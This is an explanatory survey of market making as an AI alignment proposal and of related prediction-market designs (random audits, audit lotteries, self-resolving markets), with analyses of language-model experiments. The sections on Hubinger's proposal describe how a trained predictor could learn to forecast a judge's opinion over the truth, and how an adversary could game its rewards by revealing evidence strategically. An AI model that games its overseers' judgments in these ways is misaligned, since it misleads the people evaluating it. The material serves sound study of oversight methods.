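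A false answer can sustain itself in a UMA vote in much the same way. It cannot do so in Hubinger's example of adding a list, because each claim depends on claims about shorter lists until the judge reaches a single number. But the question of whether a town should build a flood barrier does not obviously break down into smaller questions that end in something the judge can look up.

Hubinger thought a judge could, in theory, impose such an order on any claim that a computer can settle. Shah replied that people would not manage this in practice. Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that a judge should find a calculation that starts from simple cases more convincing than one that works backwards, especially if the judge knows the predictor is more reliable on simple cases. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to longer ones during training. The participant admitted that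 this seemed less natural for questions that are not calculations.

Shah himself thought circular support might be unimportant, though he wanted to see experiments. A true claim usually has many arguments in its favour, and all of them would have to fail in the same way for the predictor to settle on a wrong answer. He also thought debate was less vulnerable, because a debater can point out a circular argument if the circle is short enough to fit in the transcript. A market-making judge who sees only the predictor's answer may not know what supports it.

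### Coins revealed one at a time

Shah also doubted that the predictions would settle at the truth. He imagined a judge who has to say how many of a large number of coins came up heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge sees only one per argument. The judge counts the heads shown so far and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads.

Each revealed coin shifts the judge's estimate by 0.5, because a coin that counted as half a head now counts as one or none. If the adversary picks coins at random, the predictor cannot predict which one comes next, so its forecast also moves by about 0.5 and the adversary earns about 0.5 at every step. If the predictor always gave the true number, its forecast would never move and the adversary would earn nothing, so the adversary does better by keeping the order unpredictable.

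If 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and there is time for only ten arguments, the judge will on average see six heads and answer 501. A predictor that can see all 600 heads still gets the highest reward by forecasting about 501 at the start, so it learns to predict the judge correctly while giving an answer that is 99 too low.

A less naive judge might estimate the total from the coins shown, but this would let the adversary choose misleading examples. Shah describes an adversary that shows the judge 20 and 30, two numbers from a list of 100 numbers, and claims to have picked them at random. The judge concludes that the total is about 2,500, but it is really about 1,000, and the two numbers were among the largest. Hubinger replied that a later argument could expose the trick. In the coin example, he could also have the judge add up the predictor's answers for smaller groups of coins, but the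 judge would then have to trust those answers, which is the original problem again.

Hubinger's main reply was that an adversary that randomises in this way is not myopic. Shah disagreed, because if the predictor has adapted to random coins, revealing one earns the adversary a reward in that same step. Hubinger then explained that he meant a stricter kind of myopia, in which the adversary should take the predictor as it is and choose the best argument against it, without considering how its own pattern of behaviour has shaped the predictor's forecasts.

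That would exclude Shah's strategy, but the developers would need a way to train such an adversary. Hubinger suggested rewarding each step separately and adding oversight, and said it was "still pretty unknown" whether this would work. Shah expected this training to fail even with unlimited data. In debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, and he thought one could prove that two models trained against each other would reach a stable outcome. Hubinger's models lack this relationship because the adversary can gain at one step without the predictor losing anything.

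Planning ahead would make the incentives worse. Revealing 100 coins one at a time shifts the judge's estimate by a total of 50, while revealing them all at once shifts it by only about 4 on average. An adversary that cared about its total reward would therefore reveal the evidence slowly, even if it could reveal it all at once.

### When the false argument is more convincing

Even if training worked perfectly, the judge might believe the wrong side. Suppose a claim is false and a misleading argument raises the judge's probability from 20 to 90 percent. If the best correction lowers it only to 70, the predictor gets the most reward by predicting 70, and no further argument from the adversary would change the judge's mind. Hubinger concedes that the judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He hopes cross-examination will help, but the judge still has to understand what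 it exposes.

Debate has the same problem, though its rules give the judge a simpler task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei want a debater to lose if the opponent exposes a flaw in any of the debater's arguments, but they worry that human judges will find this unintuitive. A judge may still believe a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent shows that a weaker one is misleading. In market making, the judge gives whatever probability seems right after reading everything and doesn't have to name a loser, so an argument can keep some influence after the adversary has refuted it.

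In a 2026 paper that extends market making beyond yes/no forecasts, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different reward. At the end, the judge uses the whole transcript to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. The model that made the contribution receives that amount minus the cost of producing it. A model can therefore lose money on an argument that moved the judge the wrong way, once a later argument exposes it.

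They also show that this does not guarantee a good decision. In their example, a judge who reasons perfectly starts out preferring the worse of two options. A cheap argument shows that the other is better, but an equally cheap reply appears to refute it. Answering the reply would cost 100, while the better option is worth only 1 more than the worse one. Nobody would pay to defend the correct argument, so nobody makes it, and the judge chooses the worse option.

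A question of values may have no correct answer, and the result then depends on when the judge stops. One commenter asked what the method would do for an educated person in 1690 who wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people have argued about for centuries without settling. A predictor trained to stop after ten arguments would give that person's opinion at that point, which might depend more on their upbringing than on the merits of democracy. Hubinger would continue until the predictions stop changing, but he could not say what a predictor would do with a question that takes far longer to settle than any in its training.

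### Experiments with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) describes a small version of the method that Cameron Holmes built for a course on AI alignment. Holmes showed that freely available language models could play the required roles, but he had not yet implemented the training steps. His version therefore could not test Hubinger's argument, which concerns what the models learn from their rewards. Holmes says that the project "falls short of evaluating the effectiveness of the proposal".

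In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In each run, copies of the same model played the market maker and the trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader, instructed not to make up information, then wrote one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible. They continued until the last three predictions were within 20 percentage points of one another or the market maker had made ten predictions.

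The questions came from five sets. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge. Scruples asks about real dilemmas from online advice forums, and the two ETHICS sets cover justice and ordinary moral intuitions. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of each model's last answer with that of its first. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
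|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(For the GPT models on justice, Gho and colleagues report an average of −1.0, but their five individual results average −0.3.)

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and fell in 22. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones reason poorly and large ones have less room to improve. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model gained 11 to 18 points, which fits this explanation. But the largest Llama model gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, more than any smaller Llama model, and the largest Qwen3 model gained the most on Scruples.

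Hubinger's proposal settles a market with a human judge's final opinion, but no judge gave one in this experiment. The models also received no rewards and did not learn from one round to the next. The market maker's last prediction served as the result, and the researchers used the correct answers from the question sets only to measure accuracy afterwards. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model answers better after reading a few objections from a copy of itself. It does not show whether a predictor trained on human opinions would become more truthful, or whether its training would converge.

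The baseline is weak even on the narrower question, because it is the model's first answer, given before any discussion. Some of the improvement may come from giving the model more chances to think. A fairer comparison would let it reconsider the same number of times without a trader. The stopping rule can also count a prediction as stable when it moves from 45 to 55 percent, which changes the answer from no to yes. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both models acted in good faith and did not test how well the method works when a model is deceptive.

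They also report that market making was up to 8 percent more accurate than debate, but do not give the figures behind this comparison or explain how they ran the debates. Elsewhere they say that debate produced larger gains over its own baseline in some configurations.

Other researchers have tested debate more thoroughly, including with human judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in several experiments were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who was assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors people made with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

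*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested language models as judges of programming and logic problems with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five pairs of models. It made no measurable difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism had no measurable benefit.

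Elasky and colleagues did not test market making, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But their results are another reason to doubt that the trader's arguments caused all of the gains in Gho and colleagues' experiment, where the trader was a copy of the market maker and so had no obvious advantage over it.

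## Wagers that an expensive judge settles only occasionally

In Hubinger's design, a judge has to give an opinion at the end of every round. That may be feasible if each opinion takes ten minutes, but a careful answer to a hard question can take an expert weeks. A *random audit* makes such an expert affordable. People bet on all the questions. After betting closes, the operator randomly picks a small fraction of the questions for the judge to study thoroughly. Bets on those questions pay out according to the judge's verdict. The operator cancels all other bets and returns the stakes.

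As with cancelled markets on Manifold, a trader can ignore the possibility of cancellation and bet on what the judge would conclude. The price is therefore a forecast of the judge's verdict, even though the judge never rules on most questions.

### The cost of a rare judgment

Suppose a thorough investigation costs $5,000 and a sponsor has 1,000 questions. Judging all of them would cost $5 million. Judging 2 percent would cost $100,000, or $100 per question averaged over all 1,000.

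The reward for good forecasting shrinks in the same proportion. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a yes verdict is 60 percent and can bet on it at even odds. If the judge is certain to examine the question, a $10 stake gains her $2 on average. If there is only a 2 percent chance that the judge will examine it, the same stake gains her 4 cents on average, too little to justify reading the question. To gain $2 on average again, she must have $500 at stake if the judge examines the question, since 2 percent of $500 is $10.

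With a market scoring rule, the sponsor can arrange this by multiplying the constant b by 50, from $100 to $5,000. The sponsor's largest possible loss on a drawn yes/no question rises from $69.31 to $3,466, but averaged over all questions it is still $69.31. The change affects traders more. Moving a price from 50 to 80 percent now puts $4,581 at risk instead of $91.63. Unless the operator gives credit, a trader must set aside the full amount at risk for every question she bets on, even though she will get nearly all of it back.

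Placing larger stakes on fewer questions also makes a trader's results depend more on luck. A trader who bets on all 1,000 questions at these odds expects to gain $2,000 whether the judge examines all of them, with $10 staked on each, or only 20, with $500 staked on each. She is almost certain to come out ahead if the judge examines all 1,000, but has about a 13 percent chance of losing money overall if the judge examines 20, even if her 60 percent estimates are exactly right.

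Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argues that the main limit on cheap judging is that most people would rather have a one in a thousand chance of $1,000 than a one in a billion chance of $1 billion, although both are worth a dollar on average. The problem begins well before such extremes. Under the Kelly criterion, a well-known rule for sizing bets so that a bettor's money grows fastest in the long run, the trader above should stake a fifth of her money on a single question, or $200 if she has $1,000. The amount is the same whether the chance of judgment is 100 percent or 2 percent, because the size of the stake matters only if the judge examines the question. At 2 percent, however, her average gain falls from $40 to 80 cents. Letting her bet more does not help, because she does not want to stake more than $200.

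### A draw nobody can influence

Cancellation also makes a dishonest bet free on any question that the judge will not examine. If someone learns in advance that question 417 is safe, he can push its price to 99 percent and get all his money back. The draw should therefore come after trading has closed, and the operator should not be able to repeat it until the result is convenient. One solution is to publish a numbered list of questions and a formula that will turn a later number from a public randomness beacon into the list of drawn questions. (A beacon is a service that publishes fresh random numbers at set times.)

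The chance of judgment should not depend entirely on the price either. Suppose the head of a company reads only complaints that a market rates as more than 50 percent likely to be worth her time. An employee who wants to hide a complaint can bet against it until the price drops below 50 percent. She then never reads it, and he gets his money back. Scott Alexander, who has used such a market for moderation disputes on his blog, recommends also reviewing some low-priced complaints at random. But if the company head reads 2 percent of those, an employee who spends $50 hiding a good complaint loses only $1 on average, which is too little to deter someone with a strong reason to hide it.

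### Paying people on the questions nobody judges

Instead of cancelling the undrawn bets, an operator could settle them by comparing people's answers with one another. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this usually gets less out of each expensive judgment than cancelling the bets would.

Gao and colleagues' main example is a class in which students grade one another's essays and teaching assistants can regrade a few. A student can make the effort to read an essay properly or just glance at its length. If all the students grade by length, they agree perfectly and earn any payment offered for agreement. Gao and colleagues compare two schemes that both sometimes pay a student for matching an assistant's grade. The rest of the time, one scheme pays students for matching each other, and the other pays a fixed amount.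 The scheme with the fixed payment needs fewer checks by assistants.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Half of the essays are good, the assistant is always right, and a match pays $1. A careful student grades 90 percent of essays correctly but spends effort worth 10 cents on each, while a student who grades by length is right half the time. With the fixed payment, careful reading is worth the effort once the assistant checks 25 percent of the essays, whatever the other students do. With peer comparison, two careful students who err independently agree 82 percent of the time, while two who grade by length always agree. The class therefore earns more from careful grading, after subtracting the effort, only if the assistant checks at least 48 percent. Even then, if everyone else grades by length, a single student loses by reading carefully unless the assistant checks at least 67 percent.

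Gao and colleagues prove their result for every peer comparison scheme they knew of that could be used without detailed advance knowledge of the students' impressions. They also report that a system with fixed payments worked well over three years in a large class. A cancelled bet is the market's equivalent of the fixed payment, so the result supports returning the stakes over letting the majority of traders decide. The proof assumes that the assistants' grades are unbiased, though they may be noisy. If an assistant favoured long essays, more checks would teach students to favour them too.

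### Hanson's audit lottery

Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific controversies, in which the traders would pay the judges. The bank that holds the stakes would deduct a judging fee, up to a maximum percentage set in advance. In his example, John and Mary each bet $5 on whether it will rain. The meteorologist judging the bet charges $5, but the maximum fee is 10 percent, so their $10 pot can provide only $1.

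An "audit lottery" solves the problem by gambling the whole pot for a chance at $50. If the gamble succeeds, the meteorologist gets 10 percent, or $5, and the winner of the bet gets the other $45. If it fails, both bets become worthless and nobody needs a verdict. At fair odds the gamble succeeds one time in five, so judging costs John and Mary $1 on average. Hanson takes the idea from a textbook on law and economics. Unlike in a random audit, the traders usually lose their stakes instead of getting them back, but John never has to set aside more than $5, however large the pot becomes. Traders who dislike the added risk could bet on the other side of the same lottery.

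Hanson hoped that most questions would never reach a judge. The fee lowers the value of every contract, so traders have a reason to sell before the judging date, especially once they no longer disagree. He imagined Alfred Wegener opening a market on continental drift in 1915, to be judged by a body of geologists a century later. Wegener could have offered to bet at odds implying a 20 percent chance that he would be proved right. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or let the price stand. When geologists accepted the theory in the 1960s, his heirs could have sold his contracts at a profit without waiting for the verdict.

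This approach requires opinions to converge eventually. Hanson expects them to converge on most scientific questions but is less confident about morality, religion and the nature of consciousness. Judges could declare such a question too vague to answer, but he concedes that this solution fails if it never becomes clear whether opinions will converge.

### Letting disagreement decide what to judge

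A random draw may use an expensive judgment on a question that nobody disputes. In *Of arguments and wagers*, Paul Christiano (2014) suggests letting the people who disagree decide which questions the judge should consider. In his example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, and each hopes to persuade Judy. They bet on what she will believe after hearing both sides. If either refuses to bet, Judy can treat the matter as settled and save her time.

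If Alice and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of winning, each will risk $100 to gain $50. Judy can bet against both. She then collects $100 from the loser, pays $50 to the winner and keeps $50, whichever of them she rules for. If that is too little for her time, she raises the stakes. Eventually, either Alice and Bob accept nearly the same odds, which Judy can use as her answer, or her profit is large enough to pay for hearing the argument.

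Applying the method to every step of the argument saves more. If Alice and Bob are arguing about the number of trees in North America, they can divide the total by country and then by region, betting wherever they disagree, until the dispute is about the trees on one hill. Christiano would replace dollars with points that each represent, say, a minute of Judy's attention. To keep luck from deciding the outcome, he suggests that if there are N similar claims, no more than 1/√N of all the points should be bet on any one of them. With 100 claims and 600 points, up to 60 points can be bet on each claim. The bets then add up to 6,000 minutes, so ten hours of Judy's time can support bets on claims that would take her 100 hours to check.

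This works only if somebody is willing to bet against a false claim. If Alice and Bob make the same mistake, or would both benefit from misleading Judy, they never disagree and she never checks the claim. Having her check claims at random would occasionally catch them. Christiano also points out that either of them might make a small losing bet to persuade her, so the odds mean little at low stakes. He designed the scheme for a different purpose, which was to delegate decisions to very intelligent machines while taking up little of a human overseer's time.

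### Courts that predict higher courts

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a civilisation that settles legal questions by random audit. It has only a few brilliant judges, so people bet on how the supreme court would rule on each question. The court hears a few randomly chosen cases a year. In every other case, the market's answer is final and the bettors get their money back. In a version with several levels, each court in effect predicts what the next one up would decide, until a case reaches a court of final settlement.

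Suppose the middle court reviews one in ten of the lower court's cases, and the top court reviews one in ten of those. A lower judge then faces a 10 percent chance of review, compared with 1 percent if the top court did all the reviewing. More frequent reviews allow smaller rewards, which reduces the problem of risk. But the lower judge now has to predict the middle court instead of the top court. If each court agrees with the one above it 90 percent of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, the lower court matches the top court in only 82 percent of yes/no cases. A lower judge may also learn to copy the middle court's biases.

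Hanson would give judges a similar reason to care whether a higher group of judges would agree with them. A second market on the same question would pay out according to the verdict of an independent group, which would meet much later or receive a higher fee. After the first verdict, some money would be used to buy the first judges contracts that pay if the second group agrees. They could sell these contracts immediately, but only at a loss.

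The same structure appears in student grading. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Trusted graders check the students at the top, and peer comparison motivates those in the layers below. If the incentives at the top are strong enough, honest grading is the only stable outcome, which ordinary peer comparison cannot guarantee. However, every student must know which layer they are in.

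### Predicting one researcher's view of a history book

In 2019, Lagerros, Gooen and Van Nostrand tried a random audit and described it in a two-part report, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and a claim about the reliability of the whole book. One of the ten was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's.

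Van Nostrand first spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate. Nineteen forecasters, mostly recruited through forecasting platforms and events linked to effective altruism, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She and the forecasters answered with probability distributions to express how unsure they were. Forecasters received a base payment plus a reward for beating the group's average forecast.

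Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims with Google's random number generator and spent six hours researching them. The organisers gave her the forecasters' comments and sources but removed their probabilities and overall opinions. After reaching a conclusion, she could read everything and change her mind, but she never changed it.

The forecasters did well. According to Part 2 of the report, their average forecast had a mean logarithmic score of −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70 percent chance to a yes/no event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own initial estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5 percent chance. (These comparisons imply base-2 logarithms.) A second group, recruited afterwards from an online platform for paid tasks, also scored about −4.

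The gap between the forecasters and Van Nostrand's first estimates may partly reflect caution. A logarithmic score heavily penalizes a narrow distribution that misses, and averaging several people's distributions produces a wider one. Lagerros and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. The first estimates were also for a slightly different question, since they described where Van Nostrand expected to end up after ten more hours of research rather than 45 minutes.

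Lagerros and colleagues estimate that a group forecast cost 20 percent more than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the forecasters' time but not the organisers'. They also estimate that it gave 72 or 73 percent as much benefit per unit of cost, which implies that the forecasts supplied about 87 percent as much information as her research. Forecasting 100 claims and having her judge eight of them would cost as much as having her research 128 claims, so the audit would save her time but no money. A smaller group might be much cheaper, given how much the first two predictions contributed, but the first forecaster on most claims was also one of the best.

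Van Nostrand examined 80 percent of the claims, so the experiment hardly tested the rare judgments that make a random audit attractive. It shows that a group can predict a careful researcher's conclusions when she is likely to check, but not whether the same people would work as hard for a 2 percent chance of a large reward. Lagerros and colleagues note that rewards would have to rise in proportion to the number of claims. They had already doubled the payments after seeing the results, because the original formula was too hard on forecasters.

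The researchers call the project an exploration, with a small sample and several decisions made along the way. They also worry that the most important questions may be the hardest to delegate. A crowd that predicts an investor will reject every startup may be right 99 times out of 100 and still miss the one investment that would have earned most of the money.

### Learning the judge's habits

The forecasters had to predict Van Nostrand's judgments, and knowing economic history was only one way to do that. They could also have studied the more than ten evaluations of books and papers she had already published, to learn how sceptical she was or which kinds of source she trusted. The online workers did not know who the judge was, and they did much worse. But they also had less forecasting experience, put in less effort and used simpler distributions, so their results cannot show how much it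 helps to know the judge.

Keeping the judge's identity secret makes such knowledge less useful. Suppose an operator will pick one of five judges at random, and one of them would accept 90 percent of claims of a certain kind while the other four would accept 60 percent. The price of such a claim should then be 66 percent. The unusual judge raises the price by 6 points, but she would raise it by 30 if traders knew that she would decide. Lagerros and colleagues suggest using several evaluators for similar reasons. Hanson recommends juries chosen at random from people who have never had a stake in the question, though a panel can't correct a bias that all its members share.

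Hanson also proposes running markets on the same claim with different judges. If a claim trades at 70 percent with one judge and 55 percent with another for months, traders evidently expect the two to rule differently. The gap can be a sign that one judge is biased, but it doesn't show which one.

Lagerros and colleagues propose asking forecasters what they themselves believe, as well as what they predict Van Nostrand will conclude. A forecaster who predicts her verdicts accurately but still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. It is hard to decide how to pay forecasters for reporting their own beliefs, because her verdict can't be used to check whether those reports are honest or right.

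Another remedy is for the judge to study each question longer. Random audits make this practical, because a judge who evaluates only a tenth of the questions can spend ten times as long on each. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims. A week after the experiment, she reread her notes on the other six and gave new answers. Lagerros and colleagues found her highly consistent. This makes her a predictable judge, but a researcher who misreads a source may misread it the same way a week later. The forecasters' comments could also have influenced her verdicts, which the forecasters were paid to predict. Lagerros and colleagues therefore want to repeat the experiment on questions with known answers, without showing the judge any comments.

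## Self-resolving markets: paying traders by later forecasts

A random audit works only if the judge can answer the questions the operator draws, and no judge can establish what a rejected policy would have done. A self-resolving market uses no judge and instead pays each trader according to a later forecast by a person called the *reference forecaster*.

The reference forecaster doesn't know the answer either, but has seen much more evidence. The method relies on that forecaster usually being close to the truth, so that predicting their forecast is nearly the same task as answering the question.

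### Paying people for agreement

The simplest way to pay for answers that nobody can check is to pay two people when their answers match. Lehmann describes a computer game from 2004 in which two players label the same picture and score if they choose the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type just "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. UMA's penalty for voting with the minority has the same flaw, since it also rewards people for matching others even when they know a better answer.

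Peer prediction, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005, pays people for a probability rather than for agreement. Suppose 10 percent of the papers sent to a journal are good, and reviewers like 80 percent of the good papers and 20 percent of the bad ones. A reviewer who liked a paper should then put the chance that a second reviewer will like it at 38 percent, and one who disliked it should put that chance at 22 percent. If the editor paid for agreement, either of them would say "reject", because the second reviewer will probably dislike the paper.

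Under peer prediction, the editor treats a reviewer's "accept" as a forecast that the second reviewer has a 38 percent chance of saying "accept", and "reject" as a forecast of 22 percent. The editor then scores the forecast with the logarithmic rule against what the second reviewer says. If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who liked the paper expects −0.67 for saying "accept" and −0.74 for saying "reject", so honesty gives the better expected score. (As before, a fixed fee can make the totals positive.) But the editor has to know all the percentages in advance, and the reviewers can score higher by rejecting every paper without reading it. Each then scores −0.24 every time, while honest reviewers average −0.56.

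In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann reviews, Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had online workers play a very simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The players were shown what each combination of reports would pay, and they soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A comparison group on fixed pay was more truthful. However, the game made cheating easy, and honesty took no effort because players only had to repeat a signal they had been shown. Fixed pay might do worse where finding the answer is hard work.

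### A market that stops at random

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) combines peer prediction with a market scoring rule. Traders arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever she knows and reports a new probability. After each report, the market stops with a small fixed probability. The last forecast determines what everyone earns, except the final k traders, who receive a flat fee.

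If the last forecast is r, a trader who moved the market from q_old to q_new receives

b × [r × ln(q_new/q_old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q_new)/(1 − q_old))].

Suppose a trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 and the last forecast is 0.8. With b = 100 dollars, she earns 100 × (0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5)), or about 16.70 dollars. This is 80 percent of what she would have received for a yes verdict plus 20 percent of what she would have received for a no. A trader who believed the probability was 80 percent would expect the same profit from this move in an ordinary market. She would have earned the most by moving the price to 0.8.

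The same rule can run as a market in shares. If the last forecast is 80 percent, each yes share pays 80 cents and each no share pays 20 cents. When b is 100 dollars and trading opens at 50 percent, the sponsor owes the scored traders at most 69.31 dollars in total, the same limit as in an ordinary market. The sponsor also pays the flat fees.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest setting the stopping probability at 1/(T + k), where T is roughly the number of traders the sponsor wants to score. With T = 50 and k = 52, the market has about a 1 percent chance of stopping after each report and lasts 102 reports on average. A trader then has about a 60 percent chance of being far enough from the end for the market to score her report. The flat fee is the same whatever she forecasts, so a risk-neutral trader can ignore it when choosing what to report.

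### Why a lie stops paying

Suppose a trader thinks the probability of yes is 70 percent and reports it. Later traders will combine her report with their own evidence, which may move the price up or down. If she expected it to move up on average, she should already have reported more than 70 percent. Her best estimate of the last forecast is therefore her own belief, as long as she and everyone after her report honestly.

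A trader might still gain by lying, because later traders would believe the lie. In an extreme example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 50 percent, and the first trader has a clue that lowers her estimate to 49. The second trader, who forecasts last, has almost no evidence. An honest report earns the first trader about 2 cents at b = 100. If she reports 99 percent, as though she had a much stronger clue, the second trader copies her and she earns about 64 dollars.

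The lie works because it multiplies the odds of yes by about 100 and the second trader has no evidence to weigh against it. Suppose later traders each have a clue that points to the right answer 72 percent of the time. Some clues will mislead, but each typically multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 1.5. About 11 clues are enough to cancel the lie, and 52 multiply the odds by more than a billion. The last forecast then ends up near 0 or 100 percent, whichever is right, so the first trader does best by predicting the truth.

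The market pays the final k traders a flat fee because too little new evidence arrives after they report to offset the effect of a false report. Without the flat fee, the last trader would be scored against her own forecast.

To choose k, Srinivasan and colleagues limit how far a lie can shift the average last forecast away from the liar's own belief:

shift ≤ ¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k.

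Here δ (delta) is the minimum informativeness of a trader's clue, from 0 for a worthless clue to 1 for a conclusive one. A clue that is right 72 percent of the time has a δ of about 0.1. Every possible clue must have a probability of at least η (eta), whether the answer is yes or no, so a small η allows individual clues to be very strong. With δ and η both at 0.1, the bound is 2.22 × 0.9^k, which falls below a tolerance of 0.01, or one percentage point, once k reaches 52.

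The tolerance applies to the forecast, and the possible gain in pay must be calculated separately. With the market at 50 percent and b at $100, a one-point shift could earn a liar up to about $2.31. Honesty can still be strictly the best choice, because a trader can plausibly claim only a limited number of clues. If even the smallest available lie would lose her more through inaccuracy than it would gain her through influence, she has no reason to tell it.

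The required number of traders, k, depends mostly on how much each of them knows. Tightening the tolerance tenfold, to 0.001, raises k only from 52 to 74. Lowering δ to 0.01, which roughly means each trader has a clue that is right 57 percent of the time, raises k to 538. Traders seem likely to have clues this weak on questions about distant or hypothetical events, and few markets on such questions attract 500 informed people.

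### What the traders have to share

The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral, reason perfectly and know this about one another. They must also start from a common prior, meaning that they agree on how likely yes was before anyone saw evidence and on how likely each clue would be if the answer were yes or no. The common prior lets a trader work out from the previous price change exactly what her predecessor saw. Two economists who disagree about how labour markets work may not share one, and would then draw different conclusions from the same price.

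Each trader's evidence must also be independent of the others' once the true answer is given. For example, if the answer is yes, learning that one trader has a misleading clue must not make it more likely that the next one does too. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that existing proofs that traders are honest in ordinary prediction markets rely on the same condition, but an ordinary market can eventually penalize traders who are collectively wrong even if the condition fails.

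They also considered keeping the reference forecaster in a separate market, where she could not see the report that her forecast would be used to score. Traders then could not mislead her, but they would have a reason to report overly cautious forecasts. Suppose both markets start at 50 percent, a trader has evidence that raises her estimate to 80, and the reference forecaster will have only one clue, which is right 72 percent of the time. The trader should expect the reference forecaster to report 56 percent on average, so she would expect to earn the most by reporting 56 too. More evidence in the second market would reduce the problem, but each market would then collect only half of the available information.

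### Everyone repeats one number

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by misreporting if everyone else is honest. But the market has other equilibria. For example, if all traders expect everyone after them to report 90 percent regardless of what they know, each does best by also reporting 90 percent.

In the journal example, reviewers earned more by rejecting everything. A market scoring rule makes this kind of coordination much less attractive because it pays traders only for changing the price. With b at 100 dollars, the trader who first moves the price from 50 to 90 earns 36.81 dollars, and everyone who repeats 90 earns nothing. Honest traders expect a profit as long as each has some new evidence.

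That advantage may not be enough to get people to do research. Fifty scored traders sharing at most $69.31 earn an average of at most $1.39 each. If a useful clue takes an hour to find, most of them would rather repeat the current price. The sponsor can raise b, but the proof doesn't cover traders who must decide whether to look for evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues leave that case, and the case of traders who dislike risk, to future work.

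In another equilibrium, every trader swaps yes and no, so that someone who believes 80 percent reports 20. The payments stay the same because the formula depends only on how the reports compare with one another. Strangers are unlikely to do this by accident, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't consider it a practical concern. But it means that the payments alone don't show whether a market is always right or always wrong.

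They worry that traders could exploit a version that pays sooner by scoring each report against the one made k steps later. If k is even, traders could take turns reporting 1 and 99 percent. At b = 100, each would collect about 450 dollars for reversing the previous forecast and matching the later one, and the sponsor's total payment would have no limit. Scoring every report against the same final forecast keeps the total bounded.

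### When traders share a mistake

Suppose a widely read study has convinced nearly everyone that a policy saved lives, and the market price is 90 percent. One trader knows that the study used faulty data and puts the probability at 20 percent. In an ordinary market with b set to 100 dollars, she would lower the price to 20 percent and expect to gain about 136 dollars when the true outcome was revealed.

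In a self-resolving market, a trader whose evidence contradicts the current price has to persuade the traders who come after her. In the theory, they recognise that she must have strong evidence and change their forecasts, but in practice they may assume that a forecast so far from the others is careless or an attempt to manipulate the price. If they ignore her and the last forecast is 90, she loses about 115 dollars. Unless she can publish her evidence, she does better to leave the price alone, so the price never reflects what she knows.

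Waiting for more traders would not help, because they have read the same study. The 52 later reports remove the effect of one trader's lie only if they contain new evidence, and here they repeat the same error.

Shared evidence can also make a market far too confident. Suppose five traders have all read the same source, which is right 72 percent of the time. If each treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence and counts the source again, the price rises from 50 percent to 99 percent. If an outside outcome settled the market, traders would lose money for that overconfidence in the 28 percent of cases where the source was wrong, but a market that settles on its last forecast pays them for moving the price toward 99 percent even in those cases.

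### The last trader and price attacks

In Srinivasan and colleagues' design, the last trader's forecast determines what every other trader is paid, but she receives the same flat fee whether she forecasts carefully, guesses or makes a typing error. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging the forecasts of several reference forecasters, mainly to reduce the effect of people who know little.

Paying the last trader a flat fee at least prevents a simpler attack. If a market paid everyone at its closing price, including the last trader, she could move it from 50 percent to 99 just before the close and collect 64 dollars at b = 100, whatever the truth was. Her own trade would set the price that decided her payment. This is why the closing time has to be unpredictable. A trader who tries the same attack too early risks losing money if others move the price back.

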